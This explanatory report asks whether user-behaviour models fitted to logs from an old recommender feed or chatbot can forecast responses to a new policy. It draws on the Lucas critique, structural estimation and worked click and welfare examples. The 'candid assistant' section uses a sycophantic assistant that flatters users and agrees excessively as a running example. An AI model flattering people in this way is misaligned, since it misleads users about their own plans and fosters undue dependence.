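# Can behaviour models fitted under old policies predict human responses to new AI policies?

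## The question and the terms needed to state it

Recommender systems, which pick the next video, song or post, and chatbots both keep logs of what they showed each person and what the person did next. Engineers fit statistical models to these logs, and the models often predict people's behaviour well. It is much less clear whether the models can predict how the same people would behave under an unreleased system, or how much that system would change what they choose, want or believe. Economists have argued since the middle of the last century about a version of this problem, namely whether data gathered under one tax or spending rule can forecast the effects of another.

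### A video feed

A company's short-video feed offers a person a clip, the person clicks on it or skips it, and the feed picks the next one. Every offer adds a row to the log. Real logs of this kind are very large. In *VK-LSVD*, Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released one from the Russian social network VK with more than 40 billion rows, covering 10 million people and almost 20 million videos over six months. Each row gives the person, the clip, whether it appeared in the feed or in search, the seconds watched, and whether the person liked, disliked, shared or bookmarked it. The log still covers only about one in 4,800 of the possible pairings of a person with a video. The other pairings have no recorded response because the person never saw the clip.

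A company's engineers fit a model to their own log. The model accurately predicts the probability that a person will click, given what they have watched so far and the clip about to appear. The present feed mostly shows people more of what they already watch. The company is considering a feed that mixes in subjects each person has never tried. It wants to know whether current users would click less or leave, and whether some would come to like things they now skip. One shortcut is to run the new feed against the fitted model instead of real users and take the model's predictions as the answer.

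### Terms and notation

In this report, *s* is the item the system shows, *x* is the person's response to it, and *h* is the history, meaning everything the system has shown this person and everything the person has done in response. A policy, written π, is the rule the system uses to choose what to show or say, given what it has on record about the person. So π(s | h) is the probability that the system shows item *s* to someone with history *h*. "Policy" here does not refer to terms of service or legislation. Even a small update to the ranking model creates a new policy.

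The old policy π is the one that was running when the company collected the log, and the new policy π′ is the one whose effects it wants to forecast. Statisticians who work with logs usually call these the "logging" policy and the "target" policy, as in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026). The old policy is often a series of policies, since companies rarely go six months without changing a feed, and that variety can help the forecaster.

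A behaviour model, or user model, is fitted to the log and gives the probability of a person's next response, written m(x | h, s). It estimates the actual probability of that response, written P(x | h, s; π). The second expression includes the policy π because the same person, with the same history and looking at the same clip, might respond differently if a different policy had chosen the clip.

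Most recommender engineering leaves that π out. As Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, the usual assumption is that a person's reaction depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm behind it. This assumption can fail when people act on their beliefs about the algorithm. Someone who thinks that one click on a cat video will bring a week of cat videos may skip one they would have enjoyed. The perceived policy is what a person believes about how the system works and how it will react to what they do. A strategic user chooses responses partly for their effect on what the system will do later, while a naive user chooses whatever is best right now.

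In the model that Cen and colleagues use, the policy affects a person's choice only through their belief about it, which need not be true. A company can therefore replace its policy and see no strategic reaction for weeks, until people notice. It can also change people's behaviour without changing the policy, by posting a notice that explains how the feed works.

A quantity is policy-invariant if it stays the same when the policy changes. The economist James Heckman (2010) explains in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that analysts can safely carry such quantities over to a new policy environment. He also recalls that in the original econometric usage, invariance always held relative to a class of interventions and supported forecasts only for policies in that class. Whether click probabilities are invariant therefore depends on the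 class of policies considered. They might stay the same when a feed reorders the same clips but change when it tells people why each clip is there.

Finally, an influence estimate is a forecast of how a system will change people's behaviour, preferences or beliefs. If *y* is the thing of interest at some later date (hours watched per week, say, or interest in politics), one natural influence estimate is the difference

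E[y | π′] − E[y | π],

the average of *y* if the company switches to the new policy minus the average if it keeps the old one. The old policy is not the only possible baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also compare against a feed that picks items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The choice matters, since a new feed can look harmless next to the old one when both push people a long way from where they would otherwise have gone. There is a further difficulty when *y* is a preference or a belief. The log holds only behaviour, so the forecaster has to assume something about how preferences and beliefs show up in clicks.

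### Two predictions that look alike

This notation makes it easier to distinguish predicting the next response under the policy that produced the log from predicting responses under another policy. People often treat these as one task. Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019), in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, make a closely related distinction between predicting which item a person will pick next and predicting whether recommending an item will lead the person to pick it. Only the second prediction is about the effect of the system's action.

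The standard test of a behaviour model measures how well it predicts behaviour under the old policy. Engineers fit the model to part of the log and score its predictions on the rest. Poslavsky and colleagues split their log by time, using 25 weeks for fitting, one week for tuning and a final week for testing. A good score means that the model accurately predicts what people did in that final week, under whatever feed VK was then running.

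The held-out score is an average error over the combinations of *h* and *s* that π produces, measured against the responses people give under π. A forecast for the new feed needs a small average error over the combinations that π′ would produce, measured against the responses people would give under π′. Switching to π′ can make the model's predictions less accurate by changing which combinations occur, by changing how people respond to a given combination, or both.

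Combinations of person and clip that were rare under the old feed may be common under the new one. As an invented example, suppose that clips on subjects the person has never watched make up one row in a thousand under the old feed and one in five under the new one. Suppose also that the model predicts a 50% chance of a click on these clips, when the true chance is 10%. This error of 40 percentage points adds only 0.04 points to the model's average error on the held-out log, too little to notice, but it adds 8 points under the new feed. A bigger log of the same kind does not raise the share of these rows. If the old feed never showed such clips, the held-out log would contain no trace of the error. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on combined search and recommendation, also warns that the absence of an item from what a person was shown is not evidence that they would have turned it down.

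Responses can change even for combinations that are common in the log. The person who skips cat videos for fear of being flooded with them does so under the old feed, which reacts strongly to single clicks. If a new feed reacts slowly and the person learns this, they may click on the same clip they used to skip. A model fitted to the old log will have correctly learned the skipping and will keep predicting it. Holding out more of the log doesn't help, because the held-out rows also come from people using the old feed.

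How a failure is classified depends partly on what *h* includes. If a person discovers the slower feed only by using it, the discovery is in some sense part of the history, and the problem is that the log contains no similar history. If the person reads about the change in the news, their response can differ even when the history is identical. A richer record of the person would turn some failures of the second kind into failures of the first kind, but data on people in that situation would still be needed.

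Heckman distinguishes three policy questions: what a policy already in force has done, what a policy tried in one setting would do in another, and what a policy never tried anywhere would do. The company faces the third, which is the hardest, because it has not yet run the new feed anywhere. If it had already run the feed in one country, it could ask the second question and use that result to predict the feed's effects in other countries.

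### A candid assistant

The same structure occurs with chatbots. A company might have an assistant that advises people about work, money and family quarrels, and whose present version flatters them. The usual term is sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes as excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. A year of logs records how people relied on this assistant: how often they came back, whether they reported acting on its advice, and whether they pushed for another answer. The company now plans a more candid version that will tell people when their plans look bad, and it wants to know whether they will rely on it more, less, or for different things.

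Here *s* is a reply, *h* is the conversation so far and any earlier ones, and *x* is what the person does next, such as a message, a decision or a return visit. The policy is the model version and the instructions the company gives it. The best measure of reliance may not be in the log. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for instance, uses people's own ratings of how inclined they are to seek advice from an AI and from close friends and family.

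Both difficulties from the feed example recur here and are more severe. The flattering assistant seldom disagreed with anyone, so the log contains few responses to disagreement. Those few probably come from unusual conversations in which the plan was so bad that even this assistant objected. People's reactions to criticism in those conversations may not predict how they will react to criticism of an ordinary plan.

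The other difficulty is that a person may respond differently to the same reply depending on which version of the assistant gives it. Suppose both versions tell her that her business plan is sound. If she knows that the old version praises every plan, she will discount its praise. If she knows that the new version objects to one plan in three, its praise gives her a reason to go ahead. She would be right to act differently even if the reply and everything before it were identical. She may never have noticed that the old version flattered her, though, in which case she was not discounting its praise to begin with. Her response depends on the policy she perceives, which conversation logs record only when people happen to mention it.

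Forecasting what people will do is different from forecasting what the model will do, though the two are easy to confuse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast the model's behaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They use a method called replay, in which they take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count how often the new replies contain misbehaviour, and use the count to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. In the notation above, replay draws *h* from the old log and *s* from π′(s | h), but does not involve *x*.

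A company could use replay to find out how often its candid assistant would contradict people who had been talking to the flattering one, but not whether those people would listen, argue or leave. Over time, predicting the model's behaviour comes to depend on predicting the people's, because how the assistant treats them this month affects what they bring to it next month. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single reply may miss how user and model adapt to each other over several turns, and that patterns of use change.

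### Five views and three disagreements

Researchers have taken roughly five positions on whether forecasts about people can work across policies.

- The Lucas critique, which takes its name from the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), is the argument that fitted behaviour changes with the policy, so that success in forecasting under the old one is no evidence about the new one.
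- Structural estimation tries to get underneath behaviour by fitting people's preferences, beliefs and constraints, and then works out from these what they would do under the new policy.
- Off-policy evaluation avoids modelling people's motives and reweights the logged responses, so that whatever the new policy would show more often counts for more.
- Advocates of learned user models fit a flexible model, usually a neural network, to logs from varied old policies and let the new policy interact with the simulated people.
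- On the last view only deployment to real people, preferably in an experiment, can measure the effect, since logs gathered under past conditions, as Kim and Lee (2026), in *WatchLens*, put it, "cannot reveal how user behavior would change under new policies".

Many researchers hold more than one of these positions. Someone who accepts Lucas's argument can conclude that structural estimation is the remedy, or that the only remedy is an experiment. Most of the disagreement is about three questions.

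The question is whether people respond to the policy itself or only to what it shows them. If they respond only to what it shows them, π can be dropped from P(x | h, s; π), and a log that covers the right combinations of history and item can help a great deal in predicting responses to a new policy. If they respond to the policy itself, reweighting the log gives a wrong answer however large the log is, and a flexible user model makes the same error unless its data reflect the change in what people believe.

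Researchers also disagree about whether models built on a theory of why people choose as they do predict responses to new policies better than flexible models do. A theory gives the forecaster a basis for predicting cases the log doesn't cover. But the theory may be false, in which case its predictions for those cases will be wrong and the log will contain no data to correct them.

The remaining, more practical question is whether forecasts made from old conversations and simulated users match what happens in real use. Testing this requires recording the forecast before the new policy's release and comparing it with people's behaviour afterwards. The answer may well differ between a click in the next minute and a habit of reliance that takes a year to form.

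## Lucas's argument that fitted behaviour changes with the policy

In the early 1970s economists in governments and central banks forecast the economy with large systems of fitted equations, with separate equations for household consumption, business investment, wages and prices. The forecasts for the next few quarters were good. Economists also used the equations to compare policies, by feeding in a tax or spending plan that no government had tried and reading off the predicted inflation and unemployment. Lucas accepted the models for short-term forecasting but rejected them for comparing policies. He thought the features that made them forecast well in the short term had nothing to do with comparing policies, and that simulations with them could "in principle, provide no useful information" about what a different policy would do.

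*Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) describes the classic case, the Phillips curve, which is a fitted relation between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment had been low when inflation was high. Many economists inferred that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In the 1970s, both rose. US inflation reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment climbed to about 9% soon afterwards (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*). Lucas had a draft of his paper by April 1973, before inflation and unemployment reached these levels.

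### The steps of the argument

At the end of the paper Lucas reduces his case to a single syllogism. Unpacked, it runs like this:

- The equations of a forecasting model describe people's decision rules, meaning how much they spend, save or invest in given circumstances.
- People follow those rules because the rules serve them well in the circumstances they expect.
- Government policy shapes those circumstances.
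- So when the policy changes, people adopt different rules, and the equations that described the old rules stop being true.

The models he criticised had the form

next state = F(current state, policy actions, θ, chance),

where θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data and then held fixed. To evaluate a policy they changed the policy actions and left θ alone. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government picks its actions. A new rule then affects the economy in two ways, because it changes the actions and also changes how people respond to any given action. The standard simulation includes only the first effect. In the notation of the feed example, holding θ fixed is the same as dropping the π from P(x | h, s; π).

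Lucas described policy as a rule instead of a list of future actions because people need some view of future taxes to decide how much to save, and they can't work out a best plan if taxes might follow any path at all. Any decision rule an economist fits to data therefore already reflects people's expectations about policy, even if the equation has no term for them.

### How much of a pay rise to spend

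His main worked example is household spending. He takes from Milton Friedman the idea that people base their spending on permanent income, roughly the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven income they expect to receive. A person therefore has to forecast her income. This is hard because she sees only her total pay, and a change in it may last, as with a promotion, or be a one-off, as with a bonus.

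John Muth had worked out the best forecast for this situation. Each year she moves her forecast part of the way towards what she has just earned:

new forecast = old forecast + g × (this year's income − old forecast).

The fraction g depends on how long changes in her income tend to last. If V is the variance of the lasting changes and W the variance of the one-off changes, then g²/(1 − g) = V/W. The fraction is close to 1 when most changes last, so that she treats this year's income as a good guide to the future, and close to 0 when most are one-offs, so that she relies on a long average of past years.

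Suppose, for example, that V is half of W, which makes g equal to 0.5, and that she spends all of her permanent income, which is 5% of this year's income plus 95% of her forecast for later years. If she earns $100 more than she expected, her forecast rises by $50 and her spending by $52.50. An economist who observes her for decades will estimate this response accurately and predict her spending well.

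Now the government introduces a random yearly payment that can be positive or negative and averages zero, and she knows this. If the payment makes W ten times as large, V/W falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the best g falls to 0.2. An unexpected $100 now raises her spending by $24, while the fitted equation still predicts $52.50. Her tastes and her method of forecasting have not changed. The equation described her behaviour correctly before the payment was introduced, and more data from those years would have confirmed the equation.

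Lucas notes that the equation still predicts average spending correctly under this policy and is wrong only about how much spending varies, so how much the error matters depends on what the economist wants to know. The equation also mispredicts the response to an announced, permanent income supplement of $100 a year. The consumer would spend the extra $100 at once, but the equation allows for the possibility that the money is a one-off, so it predicts $52.50 in the first year, $76.25 in the second, and approaches $100 only over time. The error would not fade if the supplement grew steadily from year to year.

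The errors can also be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of a tax credit for businesses that buy equipment, using a method that treats every tax change as permanent. A temporary credit gives firms an extra reason to buy before it lapses. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and then stays off for five. He calculated that switching it on would raise the stock of equipment firms want about 4.5 times as much as their method implied, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce the figure somewhat.

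### Why good forecasts are no evidence

If θ is fixed, a model with small forecast errors has the economy roughly right, and accuracy over the next quarter implies reliable simulations of the next decade. Lucas argued that forecasters' own practice was evidence against a fixed θ. They mostly ignored data from before 1947, although with a fixed θ the extra years could only have sharpened their estimates. They also refitted their equations often. When an equation had erred in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted its intercept by the average recent error before forecasting again.

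Lucas thought these forecasters' habits were sensible, but they make sense only if θ drifts. A model that keeps up with a drifting θ can predict the next quarter accurately and still be useless for predicting ten years ahead. A company that retrains its click model every night is in much the same position. Retraining keeps the predictions accurate, but it also makes it easy to overlook how much people's responses have changed.

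Accuracy under one unchanged policy is no evidence about a different policy. But if an equation stayed accurate when the policy changed in the past, that is some evidence, because an equation that depended on the policy could have become inaccurate. Economists later built tests on this idea.

### Earlier versions

Lucas wrote that nearly everything in his paper was already implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and Frank Knight. He also credited the founders of econometrics, particularly Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, with anticipating most of his criticisms. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace the problem to 1938, when Ragnar Frisch criticised Tinbergen's models of the business cycle. Frisch called a system of equations autonomous if one equation could change without disturbing the others, and he thought Tinbergen had found only relations with little autonomy. In 1953 Marschak wrote that a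 government predicting the effects of its decisions has to allow for the chance that those decisions change the structure of the economy.

Marschak and Tinbergen thought that few policies would change the structure, whereas Lucas concluded that any change in policy would systematically alter the equations. For policies that did change the structure, Marschak proposed working out the new one from new data and what economists knew of the old one. Lucas's syllogism gives a reason to expect some change but doesn't establish how large it would be, and much of the later debate has been about that.

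### Two people who click equally often

The same argument works on the video feed. Let the chance that a person clicks on a cat video be

1 / (1 + exp(−(a + kd))).

Here *a* is the pleasure of watching the video, and *d* is how much the person believes a click raises the chance of a feed full of similar videos. The value they put on such a feed is *k* (negative if they would hate it). Ines quite likes cat videos and doesn't care what the feed does next. Tom loves them but dreads a feed with nothing else in it. Under the old feed, both believe a click raises the chance of a cat-filled feed by one half.

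| | *a* | *k* | Click rate at *d* = 0.5 (old feed) | Click rate at *d* = 0 | Click rate at *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Tom | 2 | −2 | 73% | 88% | 50% |

If the company releases a feed that doesn't depend on clicks, and Tom and Ines both learn this, Tom starts clicking much more and Ines carries on as before. If they come to believe that one click is sure to fill the feed with cats, Tom's click rate drops to 50%.

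No amount of old log data can separate the two, because every click in the log happened at *d* = 0.5. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the sum *a* + 0.5*k*, which is 1 for both of them. At a new belief *d*′, the sum becomes 1 + *k*(*d*′ − 0.5). If a company knows only that *k* is between −2 and 2, the narrowest range it can forecast for the click rate on the feed that ignores clicks is 50% to 88%.

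A behaviour model that gives Ines and Tom each a 73% chance gets the same held-out score whether the users are like her or like him. To tell which kind of users it has, the company would need responses from people who held a different belief, or assumptions about *a* and *k* like those used in structural estimation.

The conclusion could be true but matter little if the term *k*(*d*′ − 0.5) is small. People may care little about what the feed does later, which would make *k* small. With *k* = −0.2, for example, switching to a feed that ignores clicks raises the click rate only from 73% to 75%. People may also hardly notice the change, which would keep *d*′ close to 0.5.

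### People who do not notice or do not optimise

Some logged responses are barely decisions. A person who leaves a clip running while making tea isn't thinking about tomorrow's feed. The first premise fails for such responses because there is no decision rule for a new policy to change. How common they are will depend on what is measured, such as seconds watched or likes and dislikes.

The premise that people choose the best available rule is stronger than the argument needs. Lucas combined it with rational expectations, Muth's assumption that people's expectations match the true probabilities, and many readers treated the two as one idea. Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that the critique does not entail rational expectations. In the click example, *d* is a belief that may be false. Giving up rational expectations makes forecasting harder. The company can work out *d*′ from the design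 of its new feed if users' beliefs are correct, but it has to predict the rumours if those beliefs rest on rumour. Lawrence Klein, whose models were among Lucas's targets, responded by proposing more empirical study of how people form expectations.

A more serious objection is that people take a long time to notice a new policy. Lucas grants that adaptation is usually slow, and thinks this is one reason forecasters can keep up with it. But he replies that some policy changes affect behaviour immediately. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people keep up their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once. He also thinks slow adaptation matters too. Fitted Phillips curves forecast the first phase of the inflation of the early 1970s roughly right, but missed the shift in the curve that followed.

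Suppose Tom's belief drifts from 0.5 to 0.25 over some months and to 0 by the end of the year. His click rate rises from 73% to 82% and then to 88%. This drift hardly affects a forecast of next week's clicks, but an influence estimate for next year contains the whole error.

When a government changes policy without explanation, Lucas expects people to learn of the change gradually, perhaps mistaking much of it for noise, and he doubts that anyone can predict how they will adjust over time. He concludes that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must explain the policy to them. A company that explains its new feed would likewise have a better idea of what users believe about it. The explanation would probably also make users respond more strongly and quickly, so the forecast would improve partly because the company had changed the behaviour it was forecasting.

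### Modest changes

In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) tried to work out which policy changes are small enough for fitted equations to stay accurate. They start from an objection, already made by Christopher Sims and others, that Lucas imagines a government changing its rule once, to everyone's surprise, and never again, even though people who have seen one change will expect more. In Leeper and Zha's model, the central bank switches at random between a regime of low money growth and one of high money growth. People can't observe the regime and have to infer it from how fast money grows. A policy action has a direct effect, with beliefs about the regime held fixed, and an expectations-formation effect, which comes from any change in those beliefs. The fitted equations include only the direct effect.

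In one simulation, money grows at about 3% a year in the low regime and 13% in the high one, and people start out 98% sure that they are in the low regime. The central bank then raises money growth slightly every month for four years, by two-thirds of the standard deviation of its ordinary monthly surprises. By the end, people are only 4% sure that they are still in the low regime. This change in beliefs lowers output by nearly 4%, which cancels the direct effect of the faster money growth. In a second simulation, the bank makes the same total push in four months. People quickly decide that the regime has changed, but return to their old view once the push stops. After four years, the effect of beliefs on output is about a twentieth of what it was in the first simulation. So a small, lasting change makes the fitted equations less accurate than a large, brief one does.

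The difference between the regimes also matters. When Leeper and Zha set the two growth rates at 6.4% and 9.4%, to resemble US history, even the four-year push hardly changed beliefs.

In practice, they call an intervention modest if the direct effects the equations predict fall well within two standard deviations of their normal variation. Holding the US interest rate at its September 1990 level for four years is far from modest, with a predicted effect on output about seven standard deviations from normal. The two options they thought officials might have weighed that October, which covered only the next four months, are easily modest. But a modest change in this sense can still matter a great deal, since the tighter option raised the estimated probability of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%.

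Economists still make about the same distinction. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) treats forecasts that assume the policy will surprise the public as sensible for modest interventions over short horizons, but open to Lucas's objection when the intervention is large or long. It also describes newer methods that avoid the objection in a large class of linear models, provided the researcher has measured how the economy responds to several distinct kinds of policy shock, such as news about future policy.

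A weekly tweak to a feed's ranking is probably modest by this standard, since users have lived through many like it. The candid assistant is a worse case than it looks, because small, lasting changes were the ones that shifted beliefs in the simulations. Each reply might be only slightly more critical than before, but the difference would be present in every conversation for as long as the company ran that version. The comparison is loose, though, because the people in Leeper and Zha's model watch money growth every month and know in advance what both regimes look like, and few users study a chatbot so closely. The criterion also measures how unusual the predicted effects are, which is only a proxy for whether anyone changes their mind. Leeper and Zha acknowledge that it can mislead when people were already unsure which regime they were in.

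### How large the shifts have been

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) asked why several popular equations looked stable when fitted to data from before and after 1980. Several studies had found that the US Federal Reserve's rule for setting interest rates changed markedly around then, so by Lucas's argument the equations should have broken down.

Rudebusch built artificial economies in which Lucas's critique holds by construction. The people in them look ahead, know the central bank's rule, and recognise a new rule as soon as it takes effect. He generated 120 quarters of data under an estimated early rule and another 120 under a later one. He fitted reduced-form equations to these data, which relate output and inflation to their own past values and past interest rates without explaining why they are related. Then he tested whether the coefficients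 had changed at the midpoint, and repeated the exercise 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

The test he used detects a shift in about 5% of samples even when nothing has changed. Here people's behaviour had changed, but the test detected a shift in a median of 6% of samples and in at most 15.8%. This was only partly because the test was weak, since the coefficients also moved little. When he made output about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%. That sensitivity plays a role rather like *k* in the click example, because it determines how much a given policy change affects what people do.

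Rudebusch warns that his result may not hold for policies outside the range of historical experience. The result also depends on the artificial economy. Jesper Lindé had found significant shifts in a similar exercise, but Rudebusch objected that Lindé's economy was of a type that fits the data poorly. A feed's log has billions of rows instead of 240 quarters, so the company could easily detect a shift too small for Rudebusch's test to find, but only after releasing the new feed.

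### Tests on real data

Other economists looked for the shifts in real data, using a concept called super exogeneity from *Exogeneity* (1983) by Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard. The circumstances in a behaviour equation, such as incomes and interest rates, are super exogenous if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates those circumstances changes. A typical test fits a separate equation for the circumstances, finds the dates at which that equation broke down, and checks whether the behaviour equation changed at the same dates. If it did not, the behaviour equation held through at least those changes.

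In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) gathered every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found almost no evidence for the critique. They also tested the critique on the demand for money in Britain and concluded that the result refuted it there, as many other studies had found for other relations.

Rudebusch's simulations make this record less damaging to Lucas's critique than it seems. The critique was true in the simulated economies, yet most of the samples would still have passed a stability test. Stable equations are therefore weak evidence that people ignore policy. They are better evidence that the policy changes governments have made often shifted behaviour too little to make the equations unreliable. Rudebusch also cites several models that economists had built in answer to Lucas, using preferences and technology in place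 of fitted behaviour, that failed their own stability tests.

A company could run the same kind of test on its own log, and it would already know when its policy changed. It would check whether the probability of a click, given the history and the clip, changed after each update to the feed. A stable probability would be reassuring only if users had noticed the updates. If an earlier update made the feed respond less to clicks and Tom never found out, he would still have believed that *d* was 0.5 and kept clicking 73% of the time. The company would conclude that his behaviour doesn't depend on the policy, and would be wrong about the next update if it announced that one.

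## Structural estimation, which fits preferences and beliefs

Structural economists accept Lucas's argument. They conclude that if people's decision rules change with policy but the preferences behind them do not, economists should estimate the preferences and use them to work out the new decision rules. In Lucas's spending example, an economist who knew how the consumer forecasts her income and how noisy the new payments would be could have calculated her new response before the government paid anyone.

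The same steps work in general. Economists write down a model of what people want, what they believe and what limits they face. They use data from the old policy to estimate the model's unknown parts, change the parts that the new policy would affect, and calculate what people would choose. On the video feed, *a* and *k* describe what Tom wants and *d* describes what he believes. A company that knew all three could calculate his click rate on any feed, including one that nobody has built yet.

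### A tax nobody has paid before

Marschak made the case for structural models in 1953 with the example of a tax on a good that no government had taxed. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains that economists can still forecast the tax's effect because buyers care about the price they pay, and that price has varied for other reasons. If sellers receive $10 and the tax is 10%, buyers pay $11, and they should buy as much as they did when a bad harvest raised the price to $11. An economist who has estimated how much people buy and sell at each price can add the tax and solve for the new price and quantity.

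Heckman stresses that this requires linking the new policy to something that varied in the past, as well as knowing the demand and supply curves. The tax has such a link because it works through the price. His example of a policy that may lack one is a random tax in a country where taxes have always been predictable. If people have never faced such uncertainty, he thinks no econometric model can forecast their response.

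Marschak also noticed that many policy questions don't require the whole model. To find out how a given price rise would affect consumers' welfare, an economist needs the demand curve but not the supply curve. In his 2010 paper Heckman gave the name Marschak's Maxim to the idea that many questions require only certain policy-invariant combinations of the structural parameters, which are often much easier to estimate than the parameters themselves. Suppose, to take one of his examples, that a government wants to know how many more people would enrol in college if they expected it to raise their earnings by an extra $1,000. If students weigh the expected gain against the cost, a $1,000 cut in tuition should have the same effect. The government can therefore answer the question using past changes in tuition, even if the gain from college has never varied.

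By the same maxim, an ordinary behaviour model is good enough if people will believe that the new feed reacts to clicks just as the old one did. The company then needs only the sum *a* + 0.5*k*, which it can already estimate from its log. It needs to estimate *a* and *k* separately only if that belief will change.

### A benefit for women who do not work

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) gives an example that needs very few assumptions about people's preferences. A government with no welfare programme is considering a benefit for unmarried mothers without a job, and wants to know how many would stop working. Each woman gets an income *y* whether or not she works, and could earn a wage *w*. Without the benefit, she has *y* + *w* to spend if she works and *y* if she doesn't. A benefit *b* would leave her with *y* + *b* if she doesn't work and still *y* + *w* if she does.

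Now consider a woman in a world without the benefit, whose other income is *y* + *b* and whose wage is *w* − *b*. She has *y* + *b* if she doesn't work. If she does, she has

(*y* + *b*) + (*w* − *b*) = *y* + *w*.

Suppose a woman has $100 a week of other income and could earn $60, so she has $160 if she works and $100 if she doesn't. With a $20 benefit paid only to women who don't work, she would be choosing between $160 and $120. An unsubsidised woman who has $120 of other income and could earn $40 faces the same choice. If 70% of women in the first group and 55% of women in the second work in existing data, the forecast is that the benefit would lower employment in the first group by 15 percentage points. The government can repeat the comparison for every woman in the data and average the results, for a benefit of any size.

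Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, apply similar reasoning to a Mexican programme that paid parents to keep their children in school. Schooling was free, so its price had never varied, but the wages children gave up to attend did vary. A family offered a payment for attendance should act like a family with that much more income and a child who could earn that much less.

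The method relies on three conditions. First, the programme must not change women's preferences. Second, taste for work must be unrelated to income and wages, since otherwise women with an income of $120 and a wage of $40 might work less for non-financial reasons. Third, the data must include the women needed for the comparison, which is the overlap condition again. A $70 benefit would fail this condition for a woman who could earn $60, because her match would need a wage of minus $10.

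The forecast is wrong if women feel stigma about taking welfare. Suppose a woman feels ashamed to take it, and the shame is as bad for her as losing $15 a week. The $20 benefit is then worth only $5 to her, and she should act like an unsubsidised woman with $105 and a wage of $55. Comparing her with a woman who has $120 and a wage of $40 overstates how likely she is to stop working. If the shame were as bad as losing more than $20, she would decline the benefit and the programme would not affect her.

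Researchers cannot use data from before the programme to estimate how strong the stigma of claiming the benefit is, because nobody could claim it yet. Once the government offers the benefit to some women, researchers can estimate the stigma from the share of eligible women who decline. Todd and Wolpin point out that this estimate can mislead if some of those women were not really eligible. The estimate can help forecast the effect of a larger or smaller benefit, provided the stigma stays the same.

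Todd and Wolpin show that a policy's direct "feel good" effect doesn't distort predictions of behaviour if it adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing whatever they choose, because it then gives them no reason to choose differently. Stigma can change people's choices because it attaches to only one option.

The same reasoning suggests how a company might forecast reliance on a candid assistant. Suppose half of all business plans are sound. The old version praises every plan, so a user who knows this is still only 50% confident after her plan is praised. The new version praises all the sound plans and a third of the unsound ones, so its praise should make her 75% confident. The company could check how many people went ahead with their plans when they were 75% confident for some other reason, such as an accountant's review.

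This forecast assumes that she knows how often each version praises bad plans and reasons correctly from that knowledge. It also assumes that praise and criticism affect her only by changing how good she thinks the plan is. If criticism also hurts, it works like stigma. The logs of an assistant that hardly ever criticised anyone contain little evidence of how much it hurts.

### When choices affect what comes next

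The women in the benefit example make a single choice and think only about this week's money. Someone who skips a cat video to avoid a week of cats is thinking ahead. Economists study such behaviour with dynamic discrete choice models, in which people choose repeatedly from a short list of options and each choice affects their later circumstances. In the notation of the feed, the person compares the responses *x* by their value:

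value of *x* = u(*x*, *h*, *s*) + β × E[future value | *h*, *s*, *x*, π].

Here u is the immediate payoff from the response, given the history and the clip. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person cares about the future. The last term is the value they expect to follow from the response, assuming they keep choosing well. It depends on the policy π, because the policy determines what the feed will show after a click or a skip. Economists usually assume that people know π. If they don't, the term depends on the policy they perceive instead. The person picks the response with the highest value once a random term for passing moods is included. In the click example, *a* is the difference in immediate payoff between clicking and skipping, and *kd* is the difference in what follows.

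Many different payoffs would produce the same choices. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, explain that this is because there are more payoffs to estimate than choice rates to estimate them from. With two responses and 100 possible circumstances, there are 200 payoffs but only 100 click rates. Even after assuming that β and the distribution of the random terms are known, the economist has to fill the gap with further assumptions. In practice β is uncertain too. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that economists cannot separate β from the payoffs using choices alone, unless they impose further restrictions.

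Analysts often fill the gap by setting the payoff of one option to zero in all circumstances. This is harmless in a one-off choice, because only the difference between the options matters. But when people look ahead, it can make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose Tom uses the feed for two days, and clicking today makes a cat-filled feed more likely tomorrow. Tomorrow he would click on 60% of clips whichever feed he got. He would hate the cat-filled feed equally whether he clicked or skipped, so his dislike would not show in his click rate. An analyst who sets the payoff of skipping to zero in both feeds will conclude from the equal click rates that he values the feeds equally, and that *k* is 0. The model will fit both days perfectly, but it will predict that Tom clicks 73% of the time on a feed that ignores clicks, when he would click 88% of the time.

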